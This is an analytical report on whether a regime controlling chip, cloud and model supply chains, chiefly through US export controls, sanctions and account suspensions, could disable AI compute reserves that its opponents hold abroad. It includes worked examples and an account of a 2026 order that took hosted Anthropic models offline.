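# Whether control of supply chains could disable AI computing power held abroad

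## What a compute reserve abroad is and what it depends on

A compute reserve is a stock of AI chips, together with the data centers that house them, in a country that a particular ruler does not govern. It is meant for the opponents of an "entrencher", which in this report means a ruler, faction or regime that tries to make its hold on power permanent. Those opponents might be a government in exile, a banned party or a group of neighboring states. They may want AI for the ordinary work of opposition and government, such as analyzing documents, writing software, translating broadcasts and finding security holes in their own networks. Keeping the data centers in another country, the host state, puts them outside the reach of the entrencher's police, courts and electricity regulator.

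The police are only one way to reach a reserve, however. AI hardware comes from a few companies in a few countries, and much of it still depends on those companies after delivery. Each company has to obey the law of its home country, which makes that country a "supplier state" for the reserve. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few providers that whoever controls them can deny it to others. An entrencher that governs the right supplier state might therefore disable machines abroad without sending anyone across a border.

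Governments have already used this kind of power over AI. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic, an American AI developer, to obtain licenses before giving any foreigner access to its two most advanced models. According to Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. They write about the cyber defense of allied states, not resistance to a dictator, but their advice is close to the idea of a reserve. They recommend keeping lawfully obtained copies of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and the capacity to run them, rather than relying on continued access to someone else's service.

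### Three uses, and how much each needs

All calculations from here on assume an imaginary reserve of 10,000 GPUs, the usual type of AI chip, in the same class as Nvidia's H100. The reserve has 1,250 servers with eight GPUs each and draws about 14 megawatts. This is modest by 2026 standards. Woodward and Rogoyski describe the working unit of frontier computing as a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, costing $3 billion to $5 billion and with a power supply of 130 to 180 megawatts. At a tenth of that size, the example reserve would cost roughly $300 million to $500 million.

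The least demanding use of a compute reserve is running a preserved model for a few people. Kimi K3, a model with downloadable weights that the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 2.8 terabytes at one byte each. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes, so a server with eight of them holds 640, and five servers hold the whole model with about 400 gigabytes to spare for users' conversations. Five servers draw about 56 kilowatts, which a towable diesel generator can supply. A small staff of analysts and programmers could work this way with very little outside support. To stop the last copy from running, an entrencher would have to disable more than 99 percent of the example reserve.

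To serve many users, the full reserve could run 250 copies of the same model. If each copy handled a hundred conversations at once (an assumption for scale; real figures vary a great deal), the reserve could support 25,000 simultaneous conversations. That is enough for half a million people if one in twenty is active at the busiest moment. The hardware is easier to provide than the rest of a public service, which also needs accounts, protection against attack, staff around the clock and a network connection that reaches its users, some of whom may live where the entrencher controls the network. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of domestically controlled infrastructure for running models, for sensitive government work and critical infrastructure, at tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars.

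Training new models places the heaviest demands on a reserve. Thousands of chips have to work in step, which requires a fast network between them and a lot of power and cooling. Cruzes (2026), in *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty*, rates the cooling stress of training as extreme, compared with moderate to high for running models, and the portability of training as low, though these ratings are qualitative and not measured. The example reserve of 10,000 H100s would need roughly 290 days to perform 10^26 operations, assuming that each chip peaks at about 10^15 operations a second and that training achieves 40 percent of that. A US rule of January 2025, rescinded that May, would have put closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations under export control.

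So the reserve could train a serious model, but it would not keep up with the frontier. Woodward and Rogoyski cite estimates that the hardware and energy cost of a leading model's final training run has grown 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and they count some 550,000 accelerators in Colossus 2, a single American site. Better algorithms, however, halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. In their words, a determined state "can always build last year's model." Adapting an existing open model to a national language or a special task is far cheaper, at single-digit millions of dollars per model, and a reserve that could not compete at the frontier could still do plenty of it.

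"Disabling the reserve" can therefore mean different things. Losing the supply of new chips might end any ambition to train competitive models without affecting the analysts with their five servers.

### The layers beneath a running model

Turning electricity into an answer on a user's screen takes several layers of equipment and software. These layers differ as much in what they need once the machines are running as in who supplies them.

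| Layer | What it does | Principal suppliers | What still comes from outside after installation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Perform the calculations, with fast memory stacked beside the processor | Design: Nvidia, AMD (US). Manufacture: TSMC (Taiwan). Memory: SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea), Micron (US) | Replacements for failed chips |
| Servers | Hold the GPUs with ordinary processors, fans and power supplies | Dell, Supermicro (US); Foxconn, Quanta (Taiwan); Lenovo (China) | Spare parts, repairs |
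| Firmware | Low-level software that a chip loads at start-up and that normally runs only with its maker's signature | The chip and server makers | New signed versions, security fixes |
| Drivers | Let the operating system and AI programs use the chips | Nvidia, AMD | Fixes, support for new software |
| Control plane | Handles logins, keys, scheduling and administration | Microsoft, Amazon, Google (US); Alibaba, Huawei (China); or the operator's own staff with open-source software | In a rented cloud, continuous service from the provider; in a self-run center, very little |
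| Power and cooling | Feed the servers and carry off heat | The host state's grid; equipment makers in Europe, East Asia and the US | Electricity, fuel, water, parts |
| Network | Connects chips to one another and the site to its users | Nvidia, Broadcom (US) inside the building; telecom and cable companies outside | A working connection, replacement parts |

A supplier's size is a poor guide to its importance. Marciniak (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* that a cheap chemical can hold up chip production if it has to meet extreme purity standards and the factory needs a long time to approve a substitute. Some circuits take more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialized chemicals. The Dutch company ASML supplies the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. Synopsys, Cadence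 and Siemens EDA dominate chip design software, and Japanese firms are strong in silicon wafers and light-sensitive coatings. The table omits these companies because a reserve doesn't buy from them, but it depends on them indirectly for every chip it has yet to receive.

### Location, ownership and legal control

Control of a data center depends on where it is, who owns it, and whose law binds the people who run it, and these can involve different countries. In the United Arab Emirates, under a 2024 agreement, the Emirati company G42 owns the physical infrastructure, while Microsoft has operational control and responsibility for compliance. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026), in *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?*, observe that the arrangement lets the country expand its computing at home but cedes many security and governance decisions to an American company. Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026),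 in *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, examined the products that Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments as "sovereign", and concluded that they often change how governments depend on these companies without ending that dependence.

*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) is the best attempt to count how common foreign control is. It covers 775 data center projects outside the United States. Richardson and colleagues searched 193 countries in mid-2024 by putting a standard question to Perplexity, an AI-assisted search tool. They added manual searches where it returned nothing clear, and reviewed every entry by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in all, including some not yet built. They counted a company as the operator if it ran the facility or provided the cloud service on top.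 Few projects publish their number of chips, so Richardson and colleagues used the money invested as a rough stand-in for computing capacity.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| US companies | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese companies (including those in China) | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Other companies from the host country | 10% | 11% | 19% |
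| Other foreign companies | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| No operator found | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American firms run less than a fifth of the projects but account for about half of the investment, because they run the big ones. Among projects whose operator is known, their share of the investment is about three quarters. US companies had some role, such as financing or supplying hardware, in projects that make up 93 percent of AI investment. Every AI project for which Richardson and colleagues could identify the GPUs included American-designed ones.

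The figures are uncertain because more than a third of the investment has no known operator, China reports little, and the search question included the phrase "partnerships with large companies," which may have biased the sample toward American cloud companies. Richardson and colleagues also estimate that Washington could claim jurisdiction over 76 percent of the world's computing capacity, adding the 54 percent on US soil to 48 percent of the remainder. But the 54 percent comes from a count of very large "hyperscale" data centers, and the 48 percent from a sample with few Chinese ones, so the total is probably too high, as they partly concede. The finding about chips is more reliable for this question, since an opposition group can choose an operator with no American ties but will find it much harder to choose a top-end chip without them.

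A claim of jurisdiction also does not guarantee control. International law lets a state regulate conduct on its territory and the conduct of its own citizens and companies abroad, so a host state and a supplier state may both claim authority over the same building. Richardson and colleagues note that the outcome then depends on enforcement power, whether the company cooperates and existing agreements between the states.

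### Hubs that can deny and hubs that can watch

Political scientists call the general mechanism weaponized interdependence, a term from Farrell and Newman's 2019 article in *International Security*. Farrell and Newman argue that economic networks become concentrated over time. New members join where others already are, because a payment system, for example, becomes more useful as more banks join, and because large providers have lower costs. Most traffic ends up running through a few hubs, which businesses built for efficiency and profit. States later discover that they can use these hubs against other states.

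Farrell and Newman distinguish two ways a state can use an international network against an adversary. It can shut the adversary out, which they call the chokepoint effect, or read what passes through the network, which they call the panopticon effect. SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments, permits both, because a bank without it has trouble moving money abroad and SWIFT's records show who pays whom. It grew from about 500 firms in 22 countries in 1977 to about 11,000 institutions in more than 200 countries by 2016.

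A state in a central position has this power only if it also has physical or legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that allow it to give the order. Farrell and Newman argued that, on the internet, the United States could make companies hand over information but had no domestic institutions for cutting other countries off. An entrencher is by definition removing domestic restraints, so laws and courts that would have stopped an ordinary government may only delay it, or may have no effect.

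Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye held that interdependence usually constrains both sides and that new hubs emerge over time, an older and more hopeful view that Farrell and Newman set out to rebut. The AI market gives it some support. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a figure of roughly $30 billion, or 14 percent of Nvidia's revenue, for sales to "sovereign" AI projects, and a supplier state that frightens these customers loses sales. But such losses take effect slowly, and the June 2026 order shows a government accepting them. They also matter less to an entrencher who believes its survival is at stake. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines the term as exploiting a network position to gain a bargaining advantage. An entrencher may simply want the machines to stop, which makes the usual question about sanctions, whether the target will give in, largely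 irrelevant.

The theory fits some layers of a reserve better than others. Payment messages pass through SWIFT every day, which gives whoever controls it continuing power over its users. Nvidia supplies a chip only once. After that, power over the chip lasts only where its user still relies on a supplier for something, such as cloud logins, signed firmware updates or replacement parts. Surveillance also depends on continuing contact. A cloud company can see which accounts are active and how much computing they use, and for opponents with reason to hide, that exposure may be worse than losing the service. A chipmaker can see far less of a self-run data center that never contacts it.

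### Why the entrencher's identity matters

Edward Fishman argues in *Foreign Affairs* that a country needs a near-monopoly to control a chokepoint, and that being the market leader is not enough. His examples are the U.S. company Nvidia, which has more than 85 percent of the market for AI chips, and China, which refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths.

An entrencher in Washington would be the hardest case for a reserve. It would govern the companies that design the chips, sign their firmware, write their drivers and run the largest clouds, so it could disrupt nearly every layer, quickly or slowly. Opponents of an entrencher in Beijing would be in a much better position. In Richardson and colleagues' sample, Chinese firms outside China operated about 1 percent of the investment, and hardly any of it was for AI. Beijing's leverage lies in materials and manufactured parts, where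 a cutoff takes effect slowly, and in models. It can withhold new open-weight models, though it cannot recall copies of those already released.

Smaller supplier states have narrow but very strong chokepoints. The Netherlands has ASML, Taiwan has TSMC, and South Korea has two of the three major makers of the memory that AI chips require. An entrencher in any of these places could greatly damage the world's future supply of chips but would have almost no effect on servers already installed. Farrell and Newman add that states that share control over the hubs may have to act together to use them. A regime that governs no supplier state has to use other means, such as pressure on the host state, hacking or force.

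### Installed stock and new supply

The most important distinction below is between a reserve's installed stock, the chips it already has, and its new supply, the chips it could still obtain. If ASML stopped all deliveries tomorrow, the example reserve would still have 10,000 working GPUs the day after. If a foreign cloud company ran the reserve's control plane and closed the accounts, the owners might be unable to use any of the GPUs, even though every chip still worked.

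A compute reserve loses value if it isn't replenished. Chips fail, and without replacements the number in service falls (attrition). Newer chips also do the same work with less power, so a reserve that adds none falls behind rivals that keep buying. How much this matters depends on the use. A model that could summarize an intercepted document in 2026 can do so just as well on the same servers in 2030, but a training program that has added no chips in those four years will be far behind.

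Spare parts fall between new supply and installed stock, since a replacement GPU is new supply that preserves the installed stock. Spares count as installed stock only if they arrive before the cut-off. The owners of the example reserve could prepare by keeping 500 extra GPUs, 5 percent of the reserve, in a storeroom. They would be unable to get these GPUs if they waited until after the cut-off to order them.

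## How a government's orders reach equipment in another country

A government that wants to stop machines in another country has to work through someone who can affect those machines and has reason to obey, usually a company. An official signs an order, the company's lawyers decide what it requires, and an employee cancels a shipment, closes a support account or refuses a repair. The machines' owners may first learn of the order when a delivery does not arrive.

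US law is the best example of how a government's orders can reach equipment abroad, because the United States has the widest range of legal tools for controlling AI chips.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | How fast it works | Effect on new supply | Effect on installed stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export license requirement | Anyone, of any nationality, who exports or transfers a controlled item | Days after publication, once officials have drafted it | Stops deliveries | Applies if chips go to a new user or a new use |
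| Foreign direct product rule | Companies outside the US that make or sell goods produced with US technology | As fast as the license requirement it extends | Stops deliveries from third countries | Applies if chips go to a new user or a new use |
| Letter to a single company | The company that receives it | On receipt | Stops that company's deliveries | Can end its support and repairs |
| Sanctions | US citizens, residents and companies everywhere; foreign firms indirectly, through their banks | On publication | Stops purchases | Can end support, cloud services and payments |

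### Legal control that travels with the chip

The Export Administration Regulations are the main US rules on selling sensitive civilian technology abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security, an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces them. Its authority continues after a chip leaves the country. The law firm King & Spalding (2024) lists three events the bureau can license: an export from the United States, a re-export from one foreign country to another, and a transfer inside a foreign country to a new user or a new use.

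A transfer of this kind can happen without the equipment moving. Suppose a Norwegian data center bought 1,000 GPUs to run a bank's models and now leases them to an exiled opposition party. The chips stay in the same racks, but the regulations can treat the change as a transfer. The owner then needs a license only if a control covers that combination of chip, country, user and purpose.

Most of Nvidia's GPUs are made in Taiwan, and many never enter the United States. The US government still claims authority over them through the foreign direct product rule, which covers a foreign-made item if its maker used certain American technology or software, or a plant equipped with American tools. Every leading chip factory uses such tools, so a reserve can't escape US jurisdiction by buying from a non-American chip designer. The Bureau of Industry and Security has kept widening this claim, and in December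 2024 it added two foreign direct product rules in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). As the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explains in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024), the same package placed new controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory stacked beside an AI processor, and clarified how the regulations apply to software keys, which some equipment needs in order to run.

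The regulations can also restrict the use of a chip directly. General Prohibition Ten forbids anyone to sell, move, use or service an item while knowing that someone broke the regulations in supplying it. In May 2025 the bureau applied this to Huawei's Ascend chips, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia's. It presumed that their manufacture had involved a violation and warned that using them could be another. In its first press release, the bureau said that using them anywhere in the world was illegal, but it soon softened the wording. General Prohibition Ten matters most to a reserve that bought smuggled chips, because its suppliers would risk prosecution for every repair. A reserve with records of lawful purchases is safer, but a change in the rules could end that protection.

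### Letters, lists and sanctions

Instead of writing a regulation, which takes longer, the bureau can send a company a letter requiring a license for a particular product, customer or destination. The requirement applies as soon as the company receives the letter, and the public may learn of it only if the company discloses it.

Nvidia received such a letter on August 26, 2022. It covered future exports to China and Russia of the A100, then Nvidia's best data center chip, and the forthcoming H100. Within a week, Nvidia told investors that the requirement might affect its ability to support customers who already owned A100s. A letter about exports could also affect installed chips because supporting them involves sending parts, software and technical information across borders. In 2025 the bureau sent more letters, to Nvidia about its H20 chip in April and to the makers of chip design software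 in May. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models also applied to a single company.

The bureau can also restrict a specific customer. Once it puts a foreign organization on its Entity List, anyone in the world needs a license to supply that organization with items under US jurisdiction, including, in some cases, foreign-made ones. A listed owner of a computing reserve might try to buy through a subsidiary. To prevent this, the bureau issued a rule in September 2025 extending its lists to affiliates. It suspended the rule from November 10, 2025 until November 9, 2026 as part of a trade truce with China (Federal Register, 2025).

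Sanctions cover much more than technology. Under a 1977 emergency powers law, the US president can freeze an organization's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. An American cloud company would have to close the organization's accounts, an American engineer would have to stop consulting for it, and an American insurer would have to cancel its policy. Foreign companies are often free under their own law to keep dealing with it, but their banks need access to dollars, which the US government can threaten to cut off. A Norwegian power company might be willing to supply a sanctioned data center, but its bank might refuse to handle the payments.

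### Permission "until further notice"

On May 31, 2026, the bureau published *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), a one-page document that touches on the use of chips already in place. It deals with companies based in China, Macau or another country in "Country Group D:5", the bureau's list of states under a US arms embargo. Since November 2023, suppliers have needed a license to send these companies advanced chips anywhere in the world, including to their branches in friendly countries. The AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 regulation, moved that requirement to another part of the rulebook. When the bureau announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, exporters asked whether the older requirement had lapsed too, and the bureau answered in the 2026 guidance that it had not.

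Some data centers outside China might already have been running chips that a supplier, believing no license was needed, had sent to a Chinese-owned company without one. The bureau therefore added that, "until further notice," the guidance does not require "bona fide" data center operators who otherwise follow the regulations to stop the "ongoing use, storage, disposal, or servicing" of advanced chips.

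The bureau did not order any machine switched off, and it did not say that it could order this for lawfully purchased machines. But it listed use and servicing among the activities that an operator might otherwise have feared having to stop, and General Prohibition Ten forbids both when a sale was illegal. The permission has no end date, and the bureau can withdraw it by posting another page on its website. A supplier that doubts its right to service a machine may decline, so the owners of a reserve have reason to settle the legal status of every chip before a crisis.

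### The rule of November 19, 2026

Six months later the bureau went further and issued a rule on which customers data centers abroad may serve. Since a 2009 advisory opinion, the bureau had held that providing computing power over a network was not an export, so a Chinese company that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could rent them in Malaysia. The House of Representatives had passed a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau explicit power over such rentals. Many people saw a gap in the bureau's authority, as the law firm Latham & Watkins wrote in *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026).

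The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), controls shipments of chips and does not classify renting them out as an export. A supplier needs a license to send advanced chips to any data center, "wherever located," if the supplier knows that the data center will provide a significant volume of computing to a company with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops. The bureau will decide license applications case by case.

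The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), puts the threshold for "significant" at more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip performance in US export rules. An operator cannot get under the threshold just by spreading chips across several buildings, because the bureau adds together sites that share work over a network. The control also covers software and technology associated with the chips, which could matter a great deal to a reserve that needs updates. However, US export rules generally don't cover software that anyone may freely download, so the effect on a particular driver would depend on how its maker distributes it.

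Two provisions concern data centers that already have their chips. If a data center starts serving covered companies on a significant scale after the original purchase, its owner, its operator or whoever else makes the transfer must get a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who took no part in the original sale. Data centers that were already providing such services when the bureau published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions."

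That penalty is weaker than it may look, because the bureau is only threatening to deny the operator more chips. It does not claim that it will switch off the ones already installed, and it has no police in Malaysia. A commercial cloud company that plans to buy new GPUs every year will take the threat very seriously. A reserve that has all the chips it expects to get has much less to lose, and an entrencher that has already stopped deliveries to the reserve can no longer threaten to stop them. The entrencher could still prosecute individuals who travel to the United States or own property there, and punish companies that help the reserve.

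The bureau's rule also lists possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion, including import restrictions, new license requirements for chips and a lower standing in the export control system. Separately, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and the Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Companies based in the United States are exempt in those five countries if the exporter files reports. A reserve in Brazil could therefore get chips more easily if an American company were in charge of them, but this would give Washington more power over the chips once they arrived.

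The rule became public on November 16 and took effect three days later, with 60 days for comments afterwards. The bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), attributes the drafting to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never before seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written. The precedent would be useful to an entrencher because it suggests that officials close to a president can bypass the agency's specialists.

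### What the threshold means in chips

A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can perform each second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 can perform about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,832. The threshold of 12,000,000 TPP is therefore about 760 H100s, or 95 servers, which would draw about one megawatt.

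The example reserve has 10,000 H100s, with a combined TPP of about 158 million, or 13 times the threshold. However, the threshold applies only to computing provided to covered companies. The reserve could lease 700 of its chips to a Chinese company and stay under the threshold as long as the other 9,300 served customers from elsewhere.

The same arithmetic shows what a reserve could do if an entrencher applied the threshold to all of its work:

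| Use | Whole reserve | Just under the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Analysts sharing one copy of Kimi K3 | Five servers | Five servers, about 5 percent of the threshold |
| Public service, at 100 conversations per copy | 250 copies, about 500,000 users | 18 copies, about 36,000 users |
| Training run of 10^26 operations | About 290 days | More than 10 years |

A limit at this level would rule out serious training and a national public service but would leave a small staff with plenty of computing power. An entrencher could set a lower limit. The Bureau of Industry and Security already changes its policy on chip performance quickly. In January 2026 it agreed to consider exports to China case by case for chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and limited memory bandwidth, a group that includes Nvidia's H200.

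### Turning the rule on a reserve

The stated purpose of the November rule is to keep companies based in China and other listed countries from training advanced models on American chips. The rule does not mention political opponents or reserves of computing power, and it does not cover an exiled party based in Warsaw that uses a data center in Norway. No official has proposed using such a rule against a reserve. The idea that an entrencher in Washington would do so is an inference from how the rule works.

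The inference is still fairly short, because the executive branch can rewrite the control's list of countries, its test for who counts as a customer and its threshold. It could add the host state to the countries where exports need a license, or write a new control that names the opposition's organizations instead of companies based in China. It could also leave the control as it is and put the data center on the Entity List. Any of these steps would stop legal deliveries at once and give American suppliers a reason to stop servicing the installed chips, as Nvidia feared in 2022.

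Even the present rule could accidentally restrict some reserves, because it depends on where a company has its headquarters, regardless of its politics. Belarus is in Country Group D:5, so a data center in Lithuania that provided 800 H100s to an independent media company still based in Minsk would need a license. The company could avoid this by moving its headquarters to Vilnius, if it had no parent in Minsk. Operators also have to investigate who owns their customers, directly or indirectly. This is paperwork for a commercial cloud company, but when the customer is an opposition group, it creates a file of names and ownership records that an entrencher might later demand.

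### China's claim over foreign-made goods

On October 9, 2025, China announced a similar claim over rare earth goods made abroad. Rare earths are 17 metals that go into strong magnets and some chipmaking materials. The law firm Jones Day, in *China Imposes Extraterritorial Export Control Measures Over Rare Earth Items* (2025), describes this as the first time China had applied export controls to such foreign-made goods, and compares the method to the American foreign direct product rule.

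*Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) requires foreign companies to get a permit from China's Ministry of Commerce before exporting certain magnets, parts containing them, and "target" materials, which factories use to deposit thin films of metal on chips. The requirement applies if listed Chinese rare earths make up at least 0.1 percent of the item's value. It also applies to goods that foreign companies make from Chinese rare earths using certain Chinese processing technologies, whatever the percentage.

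Suppose a Japanese company makes a magnet with Chinese dysprosium and sells it to a motor factory in Vietnam. The Japanese company needs a Chinese permit for the sale and must give the factory a declaration that passes on the obligation. The factory may then need its own permit to export the motor. The ministry would in principle refuse permits for military users and decide case by case on items for making advanced chips or for developing AI with potential military uses.

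The 0.1 percent test probably does not cover a whole AI server, because servers are expensive and contain little rare earth. A $300,000 server would have to contain $300 worth of the listed Chinese materials to qualify. A small motor in a cooling pump might qualify easily. Chipmaking machines are the larger worry. According to Geopolitechs' *China's New Restriction on Rare Earths*, ASML was preparing for disruption and lobbying the Dutch and American governments for alternatives.

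The clauses on foreign-made goods have never taken effect. They were due to start on December 1, 2025, but China suspended the October measures in November, after a summit between Presidents Xi and Trump. On November 9, 2026, the ministry extended the pause to January 10, 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), a Reuters report. Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025), an entry in a database of trade measures, gives January 11, 2027, as the new starting date. An older set of controls is fully in force. Since April 2025, exporters in China have needed licenses for seven rare earths, including dysprosium and terbium, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026).

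Even in full force, these measures would affect only new supply. The notice covers exports and has no equivalent of the American prohibition on using or servicing an item, so it gives Beijing no legal power over a GPU already running in another country.

### Companies, courts and allies that might refuse

Companies usually obey, because a serious violation of US export law can bring up to 20 years in prison, and losing American supplies can hurt a business more than a fine. In April 2018 the Commerce Department barred American companies from supplying the Chinese telecom maker ZTE. Within four weeks ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Companies also tend to go further than the law requires, since refusing one doubtful customer costs them little. Small traders with less to lose are the least likely to obey. US officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia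 chips, and a reserve might find such suppliers, at a higher price and without a warranty.

Industry has more influence before a rule is enforced. Morrison Foerster reports that the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025 "amid protests from industry" and from allied governments. An entrencher might care less about such protests, particularly if the rule affected one small data center rather than the world market.

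American courts have occasionally stopped government orders before they took effect. In September 2020 a federal judge in California blocked a Commerce Department ban on the Chinese messaging app WeChat just before it was due to start, because American users had raised serious questions about whether the ban violated their free speech rights. A reserve abroad would have a harder case. The Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organizations operating abroad have no free speech rights under the US Constitution, and the 2018 export control law exempts the bureau's decisions from most ordinary judicial review. An American supplier could sue in its own name and might argue that the bureau has no power over remote computing. The law firm Morrison Foerster already considers some of the bureau's claims about past data center deals "contestable." But the supplier would probably obey the order while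 the case went on.

The host state can respond with a blocking law, which forbids companies on its territory to comply with certain foreign orders. The European Union has had one since 1996. It covers a list of US laws, mainly on Cuba and Iran, so the EU would have to extend the list before the law could protect a reserve from chip controls.

The record of the EU's blocking law is also mixed. In 2018 Telekom Deutschland, a German phone company whose parent group earned about half its revenue in the United States, canceled the phone and internet contracts of Bank Melli, an Iranian bank under US sanctions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2021 that the blocking law applied even though the US government had not directly ordered the company to comply with the sanctions. But it added that German judges should weigh the losses the company might suffer if forced to keep serving the bank. A data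 center operator with large American interests could ask a court to weigh its losses in the same way.

Allies have had more success when several refused at once. In June 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American technology, including equipment made in Europe. Britain ordered its companies to ignore the ban. France ordered the French subsidiary of Dresser Industries, an American company, to deliver its compressors, and a Dutch court told another American-owned company to fulfill its contract. Washington penalized several of the companies but lifted the ban that November.

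The Europeans succeeded partly because the factories, the workers and much of the equipment were in their own countries. A host state today could likewise order a data center's local staff to keep its machines running, and could take over the building if the foreign owner objected. But it could not make an engineer in California sign a firmware update or a factory in Taiwan ship a replacement GPU.

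## Cutting off cloud accounts and hosted AI models

A host state can seize a data center, but the building may be of little use if the software that runs it is in another country. Customers use a cloud company's machines by sending requests to its control plane, the administration software. Rented computing power is the easiest kind to cut off because company staff on another continent can block those requests without access to the building, help from the host state or a secret switch in the chips.

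People who use a hosted model, such as Anthropic's Claude, rent the model as well as the computing power. The developer controls the model's weights, and users only send text and receive answers. If a cloud company closes an opposition group's account, the group can run a downloaded model on another cloud. It can't do this if a developer withdraws a hosted model, because it has no copy of the weights.

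### What fails when a provider suspends an account

Suppose the owners of the example reserve had rented their 10,000 GPUs, and the cloud company suspended the account at noon. Providers differ, and any of them can stop everything at once, but services usually stop in roughly the following order.

When a provider cuts off an account, the first effect is that administrators can no longer sign in and the control plane rejects commands from their programs, so nobody can start a machine or change a setting. Anyone already signed in may keep some access for a while, because clouds issue temporary credentials that often last about an hour, though the provider can cancel them early.

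A cloud provider can also withhold encryption keys. Providers encrypt the disks they rent out and unlock them through a central key service. A machine that is already running can keep reading its unlocked disks, but if it restarts, it has to request the key again and won't receive it. Programs that fetch passwords or decrypt files through the service fail sooner, when their credentials expire.

A customer who is cut off can't reach its stored data, which stays on the provider's disks until the provider deletes it. Amazon Web Services keeps the contents of a closed account for 90 days, so the customer has that long to win a court order or a license.

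Jobs that are already running can technically continue after the account is cut off. A model loaded into GPU memory could keep answering questions until someone shuts down its machine, though users may be unable to reach it if its website belongs to the same account. A training run would continue until its next attempt to save progress. In practice, the provider has good reason to shut the machines down quickly, because every further hour provides service to a forbidden customer and other customers will pay for the GPUs.

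How much work the group permanently loses depends on where it kept its copies. Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes of weights fit on one hard drive and can be copied over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in under 40 minutes. A full save of a training run is larger because it includes statistics that the training algorithm keeps for every parameter. At an assumed 14 bytes per parameter, a save for a model of that size would be about 39 terabytes and take nearly nine hours to copy over the same connection. A group that lost its account on day 200 of a 290-day run would lose all 200 days of training if every save was in that account, but only about one day if it had copied a save elsewhere each night. Either way, it would need to find another 10,000 GPUs before it could continue.

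### The June 2026 order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The US government's order to Anthropic in June 2026 is the best-documented case of a state cutting off a hosted model. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday, June 9. Both were the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small group of vetted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. On Thursday evening Amazon, an investor in Anthropic and one of its cloud suppliers, warned officials that its researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports, citing a source at Anthropic, that the government telephoned at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat." Anthropic did not take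 them down.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the written order arrived at 5:21 p.m. It was a letter like the ones Nvidia had received about its chips. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the license requirement covered every foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the letter and nine hours after the telephone call.

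Objections to the order did not delay the shutdown. Anthropic said publicly that the order was wrong, and later showed in tests that several weaker models could find the same software flaws that Amazon's researchers had gotten Fable 5 to identify. Lawyers also doubted whether answering a foreigner's prompt is an export, a question that Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines.

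Americans lost the models too, although the order as written did not restrict them, because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, as Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. A cloud account typically comes with an email address, a payment card and a network location. None of these establishes citizenship, so a provider cannot easily tell a Canadian engineer working in Ohio from an American colleague.

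Checking users' passports at login would not have solved the problem either, because many prompts come from other companies' software, which passes them to the model on behalf of whoever is using it. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* that internal tools and automated agents can give foreign employees and contractors indirect access. To comply selectively, Anthropic would have needed to know the citizenship of its customers' staff, and sometimes of those customers' own customers.

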